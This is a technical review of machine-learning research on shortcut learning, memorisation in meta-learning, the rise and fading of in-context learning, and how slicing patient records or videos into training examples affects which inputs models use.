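The strong feature in the calculation was both easy to use and ten times larger. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They created data from two features and varied availability by making one larger or by passing the other through extra nonlinear layers. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which gives some weight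 to a less reliable feature when that helps. The networks relied more on the more available feature than the optimal classifier did, and when the difference in availability was large enough, they relied mainly on that feature even if it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, one feature was 90% predictive and the other was 85% predictive but 64 times larger, and deeper networks were more biased toward the larger feature.

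Image networks showed the same tendency. A standard network relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour led networks to make more use of the bird. But a feature's availability and its correlation with the label may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label.

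The optimiser also affects which inputs a model learns to use. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that learns features at more even rates. The images showed digits with an added pixel that revealed the label in training. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD is biased towards the dominant feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright. So learning features more evenly helps only if the dominant one is misleading.

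### When cross-entropy favours the worse feature

Simplicity bias describes what happens early in training. Puli and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why a model fails to learn the better feature later. Their own explanation uses two equally simple features.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input, the stable feature, always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, matches the label in 90% of training examples and is ten times larger. The other 298 are random noise. Across the whole population, the stable feature adds about 0.47 bits of information about the label beyond what the shortcut provides. The model classified every training example correctly, but on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. A model using only the stable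 feature would have scored 100% on both sets.

The *margin* is the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). It is positive for a correct answer and larger for a more confident one. Cross-entropy loss always falls as the margin grows, so if the model can separate the classes perfectly, its weights keep growing. Mathematicians have shown that their direction approaches that of the *max-margin solution*, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut can supply that margin with a weight of 0.1, which adds only a hundredth as much to the sum of squares as the weight of 1 that the stable feature would need.

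The shortcut gives the wrong answer for a tenth of the examples, but the model can correct those using the noise inputs. Weights fitted to the noise in those examples raise their margins and affect the other examples much less, which is another case of identification. Puli and colleagues proved that with a large enough shortcut, few enough exceptions and enough noise inputs, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so having too many parameters isn't the whole cause.

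The argument depends on the noise. Puli and colleagues note that, according to an earlier analysis without noise, the same kind of training learns only the stable feature. The absence of noise may also explain an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found little availability bias in linear models. Their data had only two features and no extra noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

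The proposed remedy, *margin control*, changes the loss so that it falls as the margin grows to some threshold and rises beyond it. This encourages the model to give every example the same margin. In the linear example, the model can do that only by using the stable feature, because the shortcut raises the margin on some examples and lowers it on others. One of the four versions tested adds a penalty on the square of the model's output, which *Gradient Starvation* had proposed for a different reason.

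Puli and colleagues tested four versions of margin control on three standard datasets. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. In classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender is the shortcut, ordinary training reached 72.8% and the four versions reached between 79.4% and 82.8%. The four versions also beat ordinary training on bird classification, where the shortcut is the background, and on toxic comment classification, where it is mentions of demographic groups. These results are averages of only two runs. Ordinary training also varied by more than 20 points on the celebrity photographs depending on the learning rate and the penalty on weights, so tuning these settings carefully may achieve part of the benefit.

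The method suits tasks in which some feature determines the label. Forecasting a patient's next visit is different, because one patient's visit can be much harder to predict than another's even when their records are equally complete. A loss that pushes the model towards equal confidence for both would make its probabilities less accurate.

### Contests between features in a language model

When two features duplicate each other exactly, which one a model uses depends on the model and the training procedure. In 2026, researchers used this to rank 37 features of text through pairwise contests. In one contest, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose, and a pretrained language model learned to sort them into two categories called X and Y. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, so language won the contest.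 They ran 1,326 contests on 663 pairs of features, one for each direction of the correlation, mostly using Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights.

A single strength score for each feature, similar to a chess rating, predicted most results. For pairs left out when calculating the scores, the predicted winner was correct 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning (further training of the whole model) and 96.5% of the time for linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations). Language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, which matters for anyone training a classifier to detect them.

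A feature's strength for probes depended mainly on how far it moved the model's average activations. For fine-tuning, that measure predicted strength less well (a rank correlation of 0.63) than how far the feature moved the activations just before the model answered (0.85). Strength scores don't explain everything, because the feature that fine-tuning picked up also depended on how the features were paired. It picked up mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but confidence when the pairing was reversed.

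In these contests, neither feature adds information to the other, but the researchers also ran a version in which the weaker feature did. They added a third combination, for example English code, and labelled it by the weaker feature. If the three groups are the same size, the weaker feature now adds about 0.67 bits. The model labelled the fourth, unseen combination by the weaker feature in 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the difference in strength was large. A failure doesn't prove that the model ignored the weaker feature, though, because the three groups also fit a rule that requires both features together.

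The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but gave their overall account around an 80% chance of being right. The passages were also synthetic, written by another language model.

### Do more data, larger models and pretraining help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason why more data might help. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which includes the description of the model itself. A complex feature is worth using when

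N × (bits saved per example) > extra bits needed to describe the more complex model

where N is the number of training examples. If using the number of days saves 0.01 bits per patient and requires a model that takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it pays off only above 200,000 patients.

One test of the theory used handwritten digits with a colour and a watermark that also predicted the label. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with those at which trained networks switched. But the length of a model's description was estimated from the extra loss a network accumulates while learning the feature, so the result may mainly show that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use.

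The theory also implies that more data can hurt, because a large enough dataset makes it worthwhile to learn complex features that work only in the training environment. The networks did eventually switch from using the digits to using the watermarks.

More examples can make the covariate worth using at the end of training while also increasing the number of steps before the model uses it. Marty and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Sahasrabudhe's finding that more data lengthens the plateau. Anyone who enlarges a dataset without training for longer may see only the delay.

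A larger model doesn't reliably help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on general image recognition, but 0.48 with worst-group accuracy when there was one shortcut. On pictures of cars where both the background and a nearby object could mislead the model, the correlation was only 0.05. Training dataset size was a better predictor on the car pictures, with a correlation of 0.41.

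The models behind these correlations differ in many ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the model's size changed. Worst-group accuracy on the cars fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the evidence for harm is weak. They also report a gap of 25 points between models trained on a carefully filtered dataset and models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. They attribute the gap to filtering alone, although the models also differed in design.

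Pretraining could help by making complex features easy to use before training on the final task begins. Marty and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Other results show that pretraining isn't a complete solution. Hermann and colleagues found that background changes also affected pretrained image networks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, including some of the best then available, on 124 misleading patterns in realistic images, and found that the models frequently relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with new patterns but reduced overall performance.

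The training objective can matter as much as pretraining. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) rewrote film reviews in modern slang or Shakespearean English, so that style matched sentiment in 90% of the training examples. They compared BERT, a language model trained to predict the label from the text, with a version of GPT-2 that computes the text's probability under each label. On test reviews with randomly assigned styles, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was close to zero. GPT-2 did worse at every size, and pretraining didn't change this. The two models differ in design, but small networks of nearly equal size showed the same pattern on artificial data. A model that predicts only the label can ignore style, which a model of the whole text has to account for.

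The contests between text features are more encouraging. When the researchers repeated some of them with a model of 27 billion weights, the fine-tuned model relied more on all the safety-related features, with the largest increase for harmful advice. Describing the intended feature in the prompt also worked better, even for lying.

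## What happens when each example keeps the same label in every task?

So far the covariate has usually been a single number, word or visual feature, but it can also be a whole set of labelled examples. In *few-shot learning*, a model receives a few labelled examples of something new and must then label another case. *Meta-learning* prepares a model for this by training it on many small tasks. Each task has a *support set* of labelled examples, which is the covariate C, and a *query*, which is the remaining input X. The query's correct label is the target Y.

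Researchers describe a task with N classes and k examples of each as N-way, k-shot. In a 5-way, 1-shot task, the support set might contain a photograph of a horse labelled 3, a fox labelled 1, and one labelled photograph of each of three other animals. The query is a new photograph of one of the five. The numbers mean nothing outside the task, so the model can learn which number belongs to which animal only from the support set. After training, the researchers test the model on animals it has never seen.

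Suppose horses are number 3 in every training task, foxes are always number 1, and so on. A model that recognises a horse can then answer 3 without the support set. H(Y | X) is zero, so I(Y; C | X) is zero too. If the designer instead shuffles the numbers for each task, a picture of a horse leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty about its label, and the support set removes all of it. Shuffling makes the tasks *mutually exclusive*, which means that the same input has different correct answers in different tasks, so no single function from queries to labels solves them all.

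When labels are fixed, a picture identifies its class and the class determines the label. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) notes that a model can memorise this binding between classes and labels and then fail on unseen classes. The model can do this without memorising individual pictures. It can correctly label new pictures of the training animals, such as horses, so testing it on those would not reveal the problem.

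### How a model memorises its training tasks

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, define *complete memorisation* as the case in which

I(Ŷ; C | X, θ) = 0

where Ŷ is the model's prediction and θ stands for its trained weights. For a given query and given weights, the support set makes no difference to the prediction. I(Y; C | X) describes the data, whereas this quantity describes the model. Memorisation does harm when the first is large on new tasks and the second is close to zero.

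Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of meta-learner. *Model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) starts every task from the same weights θ and adjusts them by gradient descent on the support set:

φ = θ − α∇L(θ; support set)

Here L is the loss and α is the step size. The model then answers the query with the adjusted weights φ. If θ already gives the right answer in every training task, the gradient is close to zero and φ barely differs from θ. A *conditional neural process* (CNP) has one network that summarizes the support set as a list of numbers and a second that combines this list with the query. The second network can learn to ignore the list.

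In their simplest experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude, and the support set was a few points on the wave. Both methods learned this easily. The researchers then added an input that identified the amplitude, which took one of 20 values in training. Because this input was accurate, it made the support set redundant. At test time, the amplitude could take any value in the range and the extra input was random. The CNP's mean squared error was about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 when the researchers trained it with a penalty against memorisation.

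A more realistic experiment used computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. The model had to predict how far an object had turned from its reference position. That position is arbitrary, so a model can only work it out for a new object from the support set. But with only 50 training objects, a network can learn to recognise each one and remember its reference position. Yin and colleagues tested the models on 15 other objects.

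They also adapted two image classification benchmarks by giving each class a fixed label. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Mini-ImageNet contains 100 classes of photographs, with 600 pictures of each.

| Test on new objects or classes | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pose error, MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Pose error, CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
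| Omniglot accuracy, 20-way 1-shot, MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot accuracy, 20-way 5-shot, MAML | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet accuracy, 5-way 1-shot, MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |

Guessing would score 5% on Omniglot and 20% on Mini-ImageNet. The pose error is a mean squared error, with angles scaled from 0 to 10. If the angles are evenly spread, always answering 5 gives an error of about 8.3, so the CNP without the penalty did no better than a constant answer. On Mini-ImageNet, choosing the class of the most similar support picture scores 41.1%, which makes the gain there less impressive.

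Two further observations suggest that memorisation caused these failures. On the training tasks, MAML without the penalty was already accurate before it adjusted its weights to the support set, whereas MAML with the penalty was near chance at that point. In the pose experiment, the models that memorised had lower training error than those that used the support set, so choosing between them by training error would have favoured the models that memorised.

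### Penalising information in the weights

A network has to store 50 reference positions in its weights if it memorises them, but not if it takes the position from the support set. Yin and colleagues therefore penalise the information in the weights.

They replace each weight with a normal distribution that has a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and draw the weight from it at random during training. They then add to the loss β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one. For a single weight, that divergence is

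½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the divergence, but it is pure noise and can't store anything. Reducing σ to 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats, because training has then specified the weight much more precisely. Summed over all the weights, the divergence is an upper bound on the information they hold about the training tasks.

The penalty applies only to weights that take no part in adapting to the support set. This limits what the network can infer from the query alone, but still lets it process the support set in complicated ways. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network, was much less effective and reduced the CNP's pose error only from 8.48 to 6.86. If β is too small, the model memorises, and if it is too large, the weights can't hold enough information to do the task.

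Yin and colleagues also tried penalising the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes from the query. They added noise to these numbers and penalised the amount of information that got through. This worked on the sine waves, but it worked on the pose task only at some learning rates. They suspect that the network avoided the penalty by computing the whole answer first and passing on only that.

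The loophole is easiest to see with class labels. Suppose 1,000 classes have fixed labels from 1 to 20. One label carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so a network that passes on only the label incurs a small penalty on its activations. But the network has to store the labels of all 1,000 classes in its weights, which takes about 4,300 bits.

The improvement on the pose task is partly due to a weak baseline. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) found that the original MAML runs used too much weight decay. Without weight decay, the error fell from 5.39 to 3.74, about half the improvement that Yin and colleagues reported for their penalty.

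### Making the tasks disagree

Rajendran and colleagues propose changing the labels instead of restricting the network. They divide augmentations into two kinds by their effect on the conditional entropy H(Y | X).

Rotating a picture and keeping its label preserves this conditional entropy, as does most of the ordinary augmentation described earlier. Such augmentation may help a model recognise horses, but a horse still has the same label in every task, so the model can ignore the support set. An augmentation that raises conditional entropy gives the same picture different labels in different tasks. It changes the support labels and the query label in the same way, so the support set shows which change applies.

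Let e be the random choice of relabelling for a task, made independently of X and Y, and let Y′ be the new label. Suppose that anyone who knows x and y′ can work out both the original label and the choice of e. Then

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(e)

For any fixed x, each pair (y, e) gives one y′, and by assumption each y′ comes from only one pair. Renaming outcomes one for one doesn't change their entropy, so H(Y′ | X) = H(Y, e | X). The chain rule splits this into H(Y | X) + H(e | X, Y). Since e is independent of X and Y, the last term equals H(e).

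Suppose dogs are labelled 0 and cats 1, and for each task a programmer tosses a fair coin and swaps the labels if it lands heads. Before the swap, a picture determines its label Y, so H(Y | X) = 0. For the label after the swap, Y′, H(Y′ | X) equals the coin's entropy of 1 bit, because dogs have label 0 in half of the tasks and 1 in the other half. The support set reveals how the coin landed. If it contains a dog labelled 1, for example, the coin landed heads, and the query's picture then determines its label. The support set therefore provides 1 bit of information about the query's label, compared with none without the swap. A model that ignores the support set can't average a loss below 1 bit or get more than half of the answers right.

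The condition on recovering e isn't met if the original labels are fair coin tosses, because H(Y | X) is then already 1 bit, the maximum for two possible labels. The theorem also fails for unrestricted shuffling with more than two classes. Five labels have 120 possible orders, so H(e) is about 6.9 bits, but the entropy of a single label out of five is at most 2.3 bits. You can't tell from a horse labelled 3 how the other four labels moved. Shuffling still raises the conditional entropy, but only from 0 to 2.3 bits. The formula would hold exactly if the programmer moved every label forward by the same random number of places, with 5 followed by 1.

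For tasks with numerical answers, Rajendran and colleagues add the same random amount to every answer in the task. In the pose experiment, this is equivalent to choosing a different reference position for the object. It reduced the error of MAML without weight decay from 3.74 to 2.34, close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues achieved with their penalty.

Relabelling works well here because class numbers and reference positions are conventions. It would not work in an example from Yin and colleagues, where a system recommends drugs from a patient's symptoms and uses the patient's responses to earlier prescriptions as the support set. The system could learn to recognise the patients in its training data and ignore their past responses. Shuffling the drugs can't prevent this, because the symptoms affect which drug is right.

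### Shuffled labels or more varied tasks?

Shuffling labels usually gives the same example different labels in different tasks and also increases the variety of tasks. Rajendran and colleagues separated these effects in 5-way 1-shot classification by comparing three ways of building the training tasks. In the first, they divided the classes into fixed groups of five, with fixed labels. In the second, they kept the groups but shuffled the labels within each one. In the third, they drew five classes at random for every task and shuffled their labels.

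| Dataset and method | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | Random groups, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

For MAML on Mini-ImageNet, shuffling the labels accounts for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained, and mixing the groups accounts for the other 3.3. Shuffling the labels made no difference to prototypical networks, which need the support set because they classify a query by comparing it with the support pictures. Yet they too scored only 32.5% with fixed groups, so poor accuracy on new classes doesn't prove that a model ignores its support set. Rajendran and colleagues saw the same ambiguity within MAML. With fixed labels, one run ignored the support set, while another that differed only in its random start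 used it on training tasks but still failed on new ones.

Omniglot is the exception, with 98.1% accuracy even when every label stayed fixed. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that a model can avoid memorisation, even when the tasks permit it, if there is enough training data. Omniglot has more classes than Mini-ImageNet but fewer pictures (about 32,000 compared with 60,000), so the number of pictures alone can't explain the result. A model that memorises fixed labels has to store another one for each new class, while a rule for comparing the query with the support pictures stays the same size. With enough classes, the comparison may be easier to learn.

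But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues found an accuracy of 7.8% on the same dataset with fixed labels. Their tasks had 20 classes instead of five, and they grouped the classes differently. Rajendran and colleagues also used early stopping, keeping the version of the model from before its performance on held-out tasks declined. Together, the results show that fixed labels allow a model to ignore the support set but don't force it to.

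### Knowledge in the weights or in the context

In *in-context learning*, a transformer learns from worked examples in its input without changing its weights. In *in-weights learning*, it answers from associations that training has stored in its weights. When each example keeps the same label in every task, both can give the right answer.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models on Omniglot characters that each kept the same label throughout training. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by a query. In some sequences, called bursty, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images. To test in-context learning, they used new characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters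 with their usual labels, but left the query's character out of the context.

Raising the share of bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In another experiment, the researchers gave each character several possible labels and chose one at random for each sequence. In-context learning became stronger as the number of possible labels grew. Most models were good at only one of the two kinds of learning, but a single model could do both when a few characters were common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language.

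These models trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, even though the context of every training sequence contained the answer. A falling loss therefore does not show that a model still uses the examples in its context.

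One comparison in the same work, which kept the total number of images the same, also helps to explain the Omniglot exception. Training on 12,800 characters with 20 images each (most of them rotated or flipped versions of the originals) led to a higher peak and a slower decline than training on 1,600 characters with 160 images each, so the number of classes matters separately from the amount of data. Penalising large weights also slowed the decline and may have prevented it, which fits the idea that memorising labels requires more information in the weights.

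### Why context use fades

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the decline with a model made of two predictors and a gate. One predictor remembers each input's label, the other combines the labels in the context, and the gate learns which of them to trust for each input. If there are M possible labels and the model has seen an input n times, the best possible memory has an excess log loss of about

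(M − 1)/2 × (ln n)/n nats

With ten labels, this is about 0.21 nats after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor doesn't improve in the same way, because irrelevant examples in the context always leave it with some error. The gate therefore favours the context while an input is rare and may switch to memory after many examples of it. Transformers trained on artificial data similarly lost in-context learning sooner for common classes than for rare ones.

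This theory does not settle what happens when both predictors could be equally accurate. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines that case in a small transformer that receives two labelled characters and a query. The paper's flip test swaps the two labels in the context. A model that uses the context gives the swapped label, while a model that relies on its weights gives the label from training. During training, the network switched from giving the swapped label to giving the label from training.

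The final network still used the context, but only as a list of possible answers. It no longer learned anything from how the context paired characters with labels. Instead, it remembered which label went with the query and picked that label out of the context, with 98.7% accuracy even when the label stood next to the wrong character. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network did little better than chance. Changing the context can therefore change the prediction, so this isn't complete memorisation as Yin and colleagues define it.

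Singh and colleagues suggest that the memorised route eventually dominates because it matches the query to a fixed label, whereas the in-context route matches it to a different drawing each time. When they tested this by putting the exact query image in the context, in-context learning persisted, and a 12-layer transformer showed no sign of a decline either.

### Changing the labels from sequence to sequence

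Reassigning labels at random in every sequence prevents the model from relying on memorised pairs of examples and labels. For outputs made of several symbols, *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) does this by swapping symbols. For example, if one version of a dataset pairs "jump" with J and "run twice" with R R, another pairs "jump" with R and "run twice" with J J.

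However, reassigning labels can slow training. When Singh and colleagues (2025) trained their small transformer only on reassigned labels, the loss plateaued for a long time. With fixed labels, the same kind of network quickly learned to use the context. It also learned quickly from reassigned labels when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network already trained on fixed ones. In-context learning and the memorised route apparently share some components, so learning one can help the network learn the other at first.

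The plateau can be less of an obstacle. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed labels with labels reassigned in every sequence, using four transformers. With fixed labels, accuracy on the in-context test rose early, then declined as in-weights learning improved. With reassigned labels, all four models reached nearly 100% within a million steps, though the tasks used only two labels, which may have made them easier. A network that applied one four-layer block three times learned to use the context earlier than an ordinary 12-layer network, and it kept more of that ability when labels were fixed.

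Labels can also be stable for a while and then change. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) varied how stable the correct answers were during training and how reliable the context was. On a sine-wave task, greater stability sharply reduced the preference for in-context learning. On Omniglot, the reliability of the context labels mattered most, unless the answers were very stable. Reassigning labels therefore encourages a model to use its context, but only if the examples there are usually right.

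The number of training tasks can determine whether a model memorises them, even when the context is always necessary. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network memorised them all and used the context only to identify which one had generated the sequence. With an intermediate number, it first learned to estimate any chain's probabilities from the context, then switched to memorising the training chains. Above a second threshold, it appeared to keep the general method indefinitely. Even the networks that memorised used their context, so they could have passed a test for context use and still failed on a new chain.

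### Language models with examples in the prompt

A pretrained language model can already use examples, and further training can weaken that ability. Chan and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorise which cities eight people lived in. They then stated in the prompt that one of these people lived in a different city, and asked where that person lived. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the retrained one sometimes gave the memorised city. However, the test was very small, and the prompt directly contradicted the training data.

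In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical case by fine-tuning four open language models on tasks such as translation, with up to five worked examples in each training prompt. Shuffling the answers would make no sense here, because a sentence has only certain correct translations. But researchers still have to choose which examples accompany each sentence, and many earlier researchers had chosen them at random.

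Models fine-tuned with random examples learned to translate but gradually stopped using the examples. At test time, even a closely related example in the prompt barely improved their translations, and with such examples they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. A randomly chosen sentence seldom helps translate another, so the examples contributed little information during training even though all were correct.

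Models trained with only the most similar examples used related examples well, but in translation they did worse when the prompt contained nothing similar. They were also more likely to copy an answer from the context whether or not it fitted. Malu and colleagues got more consistent results by mixing prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among several random ones. They also added some paraphrases of the sentence to be translated, paired with the correct translation. Without these paraphrases, accuracy fell for test sentences that had a very similar example in the prompt.

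## How does cutting sequences into training examples decide which inputs matter?

In the translation experiments, researchers chose which examples to place beside each sentence. When the data are long sequences, such as medical records, videos or texts, researchers also have to choose where to cut them. A program called a *slicer* does this by picking three positions in each sequence: the start of the input, the cut where the input ends, and the target. The elapsed time is the distance from the cut to the target.

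### Four ways to cut a record

Suppose a hospital sees every patient once a year for the same number of years. For simplicity, let the input be a single visit, including whatever it records about the patient's history, so that the start and the cut coincide. In the table, "position" means where that visit falls in the patient's record.

| Slicing design | Elapsed time | Position | History |
|---|---|---|---|
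| Fixed end, varying start (the target is always the last visit) | Worthless if the history identifies the record, otherwise informative | Reveals the elapsed time, so a model needs only one of the two | Informative, and sometimes enough by itself |
| Fixed start, varying target | Informative whenever patients change | Never varies, so worthless | Informative, but doesn't show which later visit is the target |
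| Both random | Informative whenever patients change | Informative if the pace of change depends on the stage of the disease | Informative |
| Constant gap | Never varies, so worthless | Informative if the pace of change depends on the stage of the disease | Informative |

EHRFlow starts at a random visit and picks a horizon from a fixed set, which is close to the third design. A rule that always takes the next visit keeps the gap at one visit, but the number of days in that gap varies if patients return irregularly.

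Suppose a patient's results are so unusual that any visit identifies the record. After a first visit, the patient passes through four distinct states, A, B, C and D, at yearly intervals. With a fixed end, the slicer pairs the first visit and the visits in states A, B and C with D. The horizons are four, three, two and one years, all equally likely, but the target is always D. A model that can identify the patient can forecast D with certainty, so ignoring the horizon does not increase its training error. If a doctor then asks for the patient's state one year after the first visit, a model that ignores the horizon forecasts D instead of A.

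With a fixed start, the slicer pairs the first visit with A, B, C and D in turn. The visit alone leaves four equally likely answers and the horizon determines which is right, so ignoring it costs log 4, or about 1.39 nats (2 bits). If the slicer picks both visits at random, there are ten possible pairs. Four of them start from the first visit, three from the visit in state A, two from B and one from C, so the average cost of ignoring the horizon is

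(4 log 4 + 3 log 3 + 2 log 2 + 1 log 1) / 10 ≈ 1.02 nats

A fixed end doesn't always make the elapsed time worthless. Suppose that a disease is either active or inactive, that it has a 10% chance of switching each year, and that the model receives only the current state. If the state matches the original with probability p, then a year later it matches with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). The difference between p and 1 − p therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each year, which gives

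P(same state after t years) = ½(1 + 0.8^t)

The probability of "no change" is 0.90 after one year and about 0.55 after ten. Thousands of patients share the same input, so the model can't identify a record from it, and it predicts better if it uses the elapsed time. If half of the slices span one year and half span ten, the best model that ignores time assigns "no change" a probability of 0.73 in both cases. Its loss is about 0.08 nats higher than that of a model that uses the time. This difference is much smaller than 1.39 nats, so the model may be slow to learn to use the time.

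Even this gain can disappear if the inputs are detailed enough to identify the patient, because the model can then memorise the patient's target. Memorising is especially effective when the slices have a fixed end, since ten slices of one record then share the same target and a model that memorises it gets all ten right.

### Counting back from the outcome

Medical researchers often fix the end of the sequence because they want to predict a particular event. In a *case-control study*, they compare cases, who had the event, with controls, who didn't. They often choose each case's window of records by counting back from the event. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) explains why models from such studies can fail in practice. Every case's window is the same distance from the event, so the data can't show how the signs of disease change as the event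 approaches. A doctor can't reproduce the window, because nobody knows in advance that a patient is three months from a diagnosis.

They give the discovery of Lyme disease as an example. The disease begins with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and later by arthritis. The researchers who described it in 1976 studied patients who already had arthritis, and they connected the arthritis to the rash but not to the earlier bite.

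To measure the effect on a predictive model, Yuan and colleagues used childbirth, which has an unusually clear timeline. From American insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 similar women who didn't. They trained one set of models on a month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. These models did well on test windows of the same kind.

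The same models then had to use claims from January to predict who would give birth that year, a forecast someone could actually make in January. Performance collapsed, largely because the models missed births. A woman who gives birth in December usually isn't pregnant in January, so her January claims contain little relevant information. The models should have been unsure about these women but were highly confident that they would not give birth. Models trained on January claims from the start had intermediate accuracy and were appropriately uncertain about late births.

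A recurrent neural network, a more powerful model that processes events in order, beat logistic regression on the windows counted back from birth but did worse than it on the January claims.

The length of the window can also affect whether a study finds an effect. A Spanish study that looked at one year of diet found fewer heart attacks among people who consumed the most olive oil, but an Italian study that looked at two years did not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with records from almost 100,000 participants in a long-running study of nurses. The simulations with one-year windows reproduced the protective effect, but only 41% of those with two-year windows found a significant effect.

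How much this kind of slicing exaggerates an association depends on how quickly patients change before the event, which researchers often haven't observed. For one blood protein linked to heart attacks, Yuan and colleagues simulated several gradual paths from a healthy level to the level measured at the heart attack. Depending on the path, the association in samples taken at random times was between 17% and 64% of the published association.

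They recommend three changes to the slicing. Researchers can count back a random length of time, as long as the windows reach back to before the disease began. They can instead take several windows from each person and weight them by how common each stage is, or start from a date that a doctor would know at the time, such as a birthday or January 1.

In *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, Paz (2025) proposes a similar rule for predicting which students will drop out. The designer fixes an observation date and excludes any predictor that depends on later events. For example, the rule excludes the number of semesters a student eventually completes, because that number almost reveals whether the student dropped out.

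### When the time remaining is the target

Survival analysis also involves a fixed end, but it predicts the time remaining until an event rather than the final state. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) describes a dynamic version in which a model makes new predictions as a patient's record grows.

A model can be trained on every *prefix* of a record, meaning the record up to the first day, up to the second day, and so on. Suppose a coma patient wakes four days after admission, and the target is the number of days until waking. Prefixes that end zero, one, two and three days after admission have targets of four, three, two and one. If the model recognises the patient but ignores how much of the stay has passed, the four targets are equally likely, so its average log loss is at least log 4. If the target were instead the patient's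 final state, awake, it would be the same for all four prefixes, and knowing how much of the stay had passed wouldn't help the model.

Some patients are still unconscious when data collection ends. Chen advises against discarding their records, because these patients may have characteristics that make them less likely to wake, such as very abnormal brain activity. Prefixes of their records can still show that the wait until waking was longer than a certain number of days.

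In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robotics model to predict the time remaining in a task. The model receives an instruction and eight video frames, and predicts how many seconds before completion each frame was taken. The labels come from timestamps, so the researchers could use more than 7,000 hours of video without having people rate the robots' progress.

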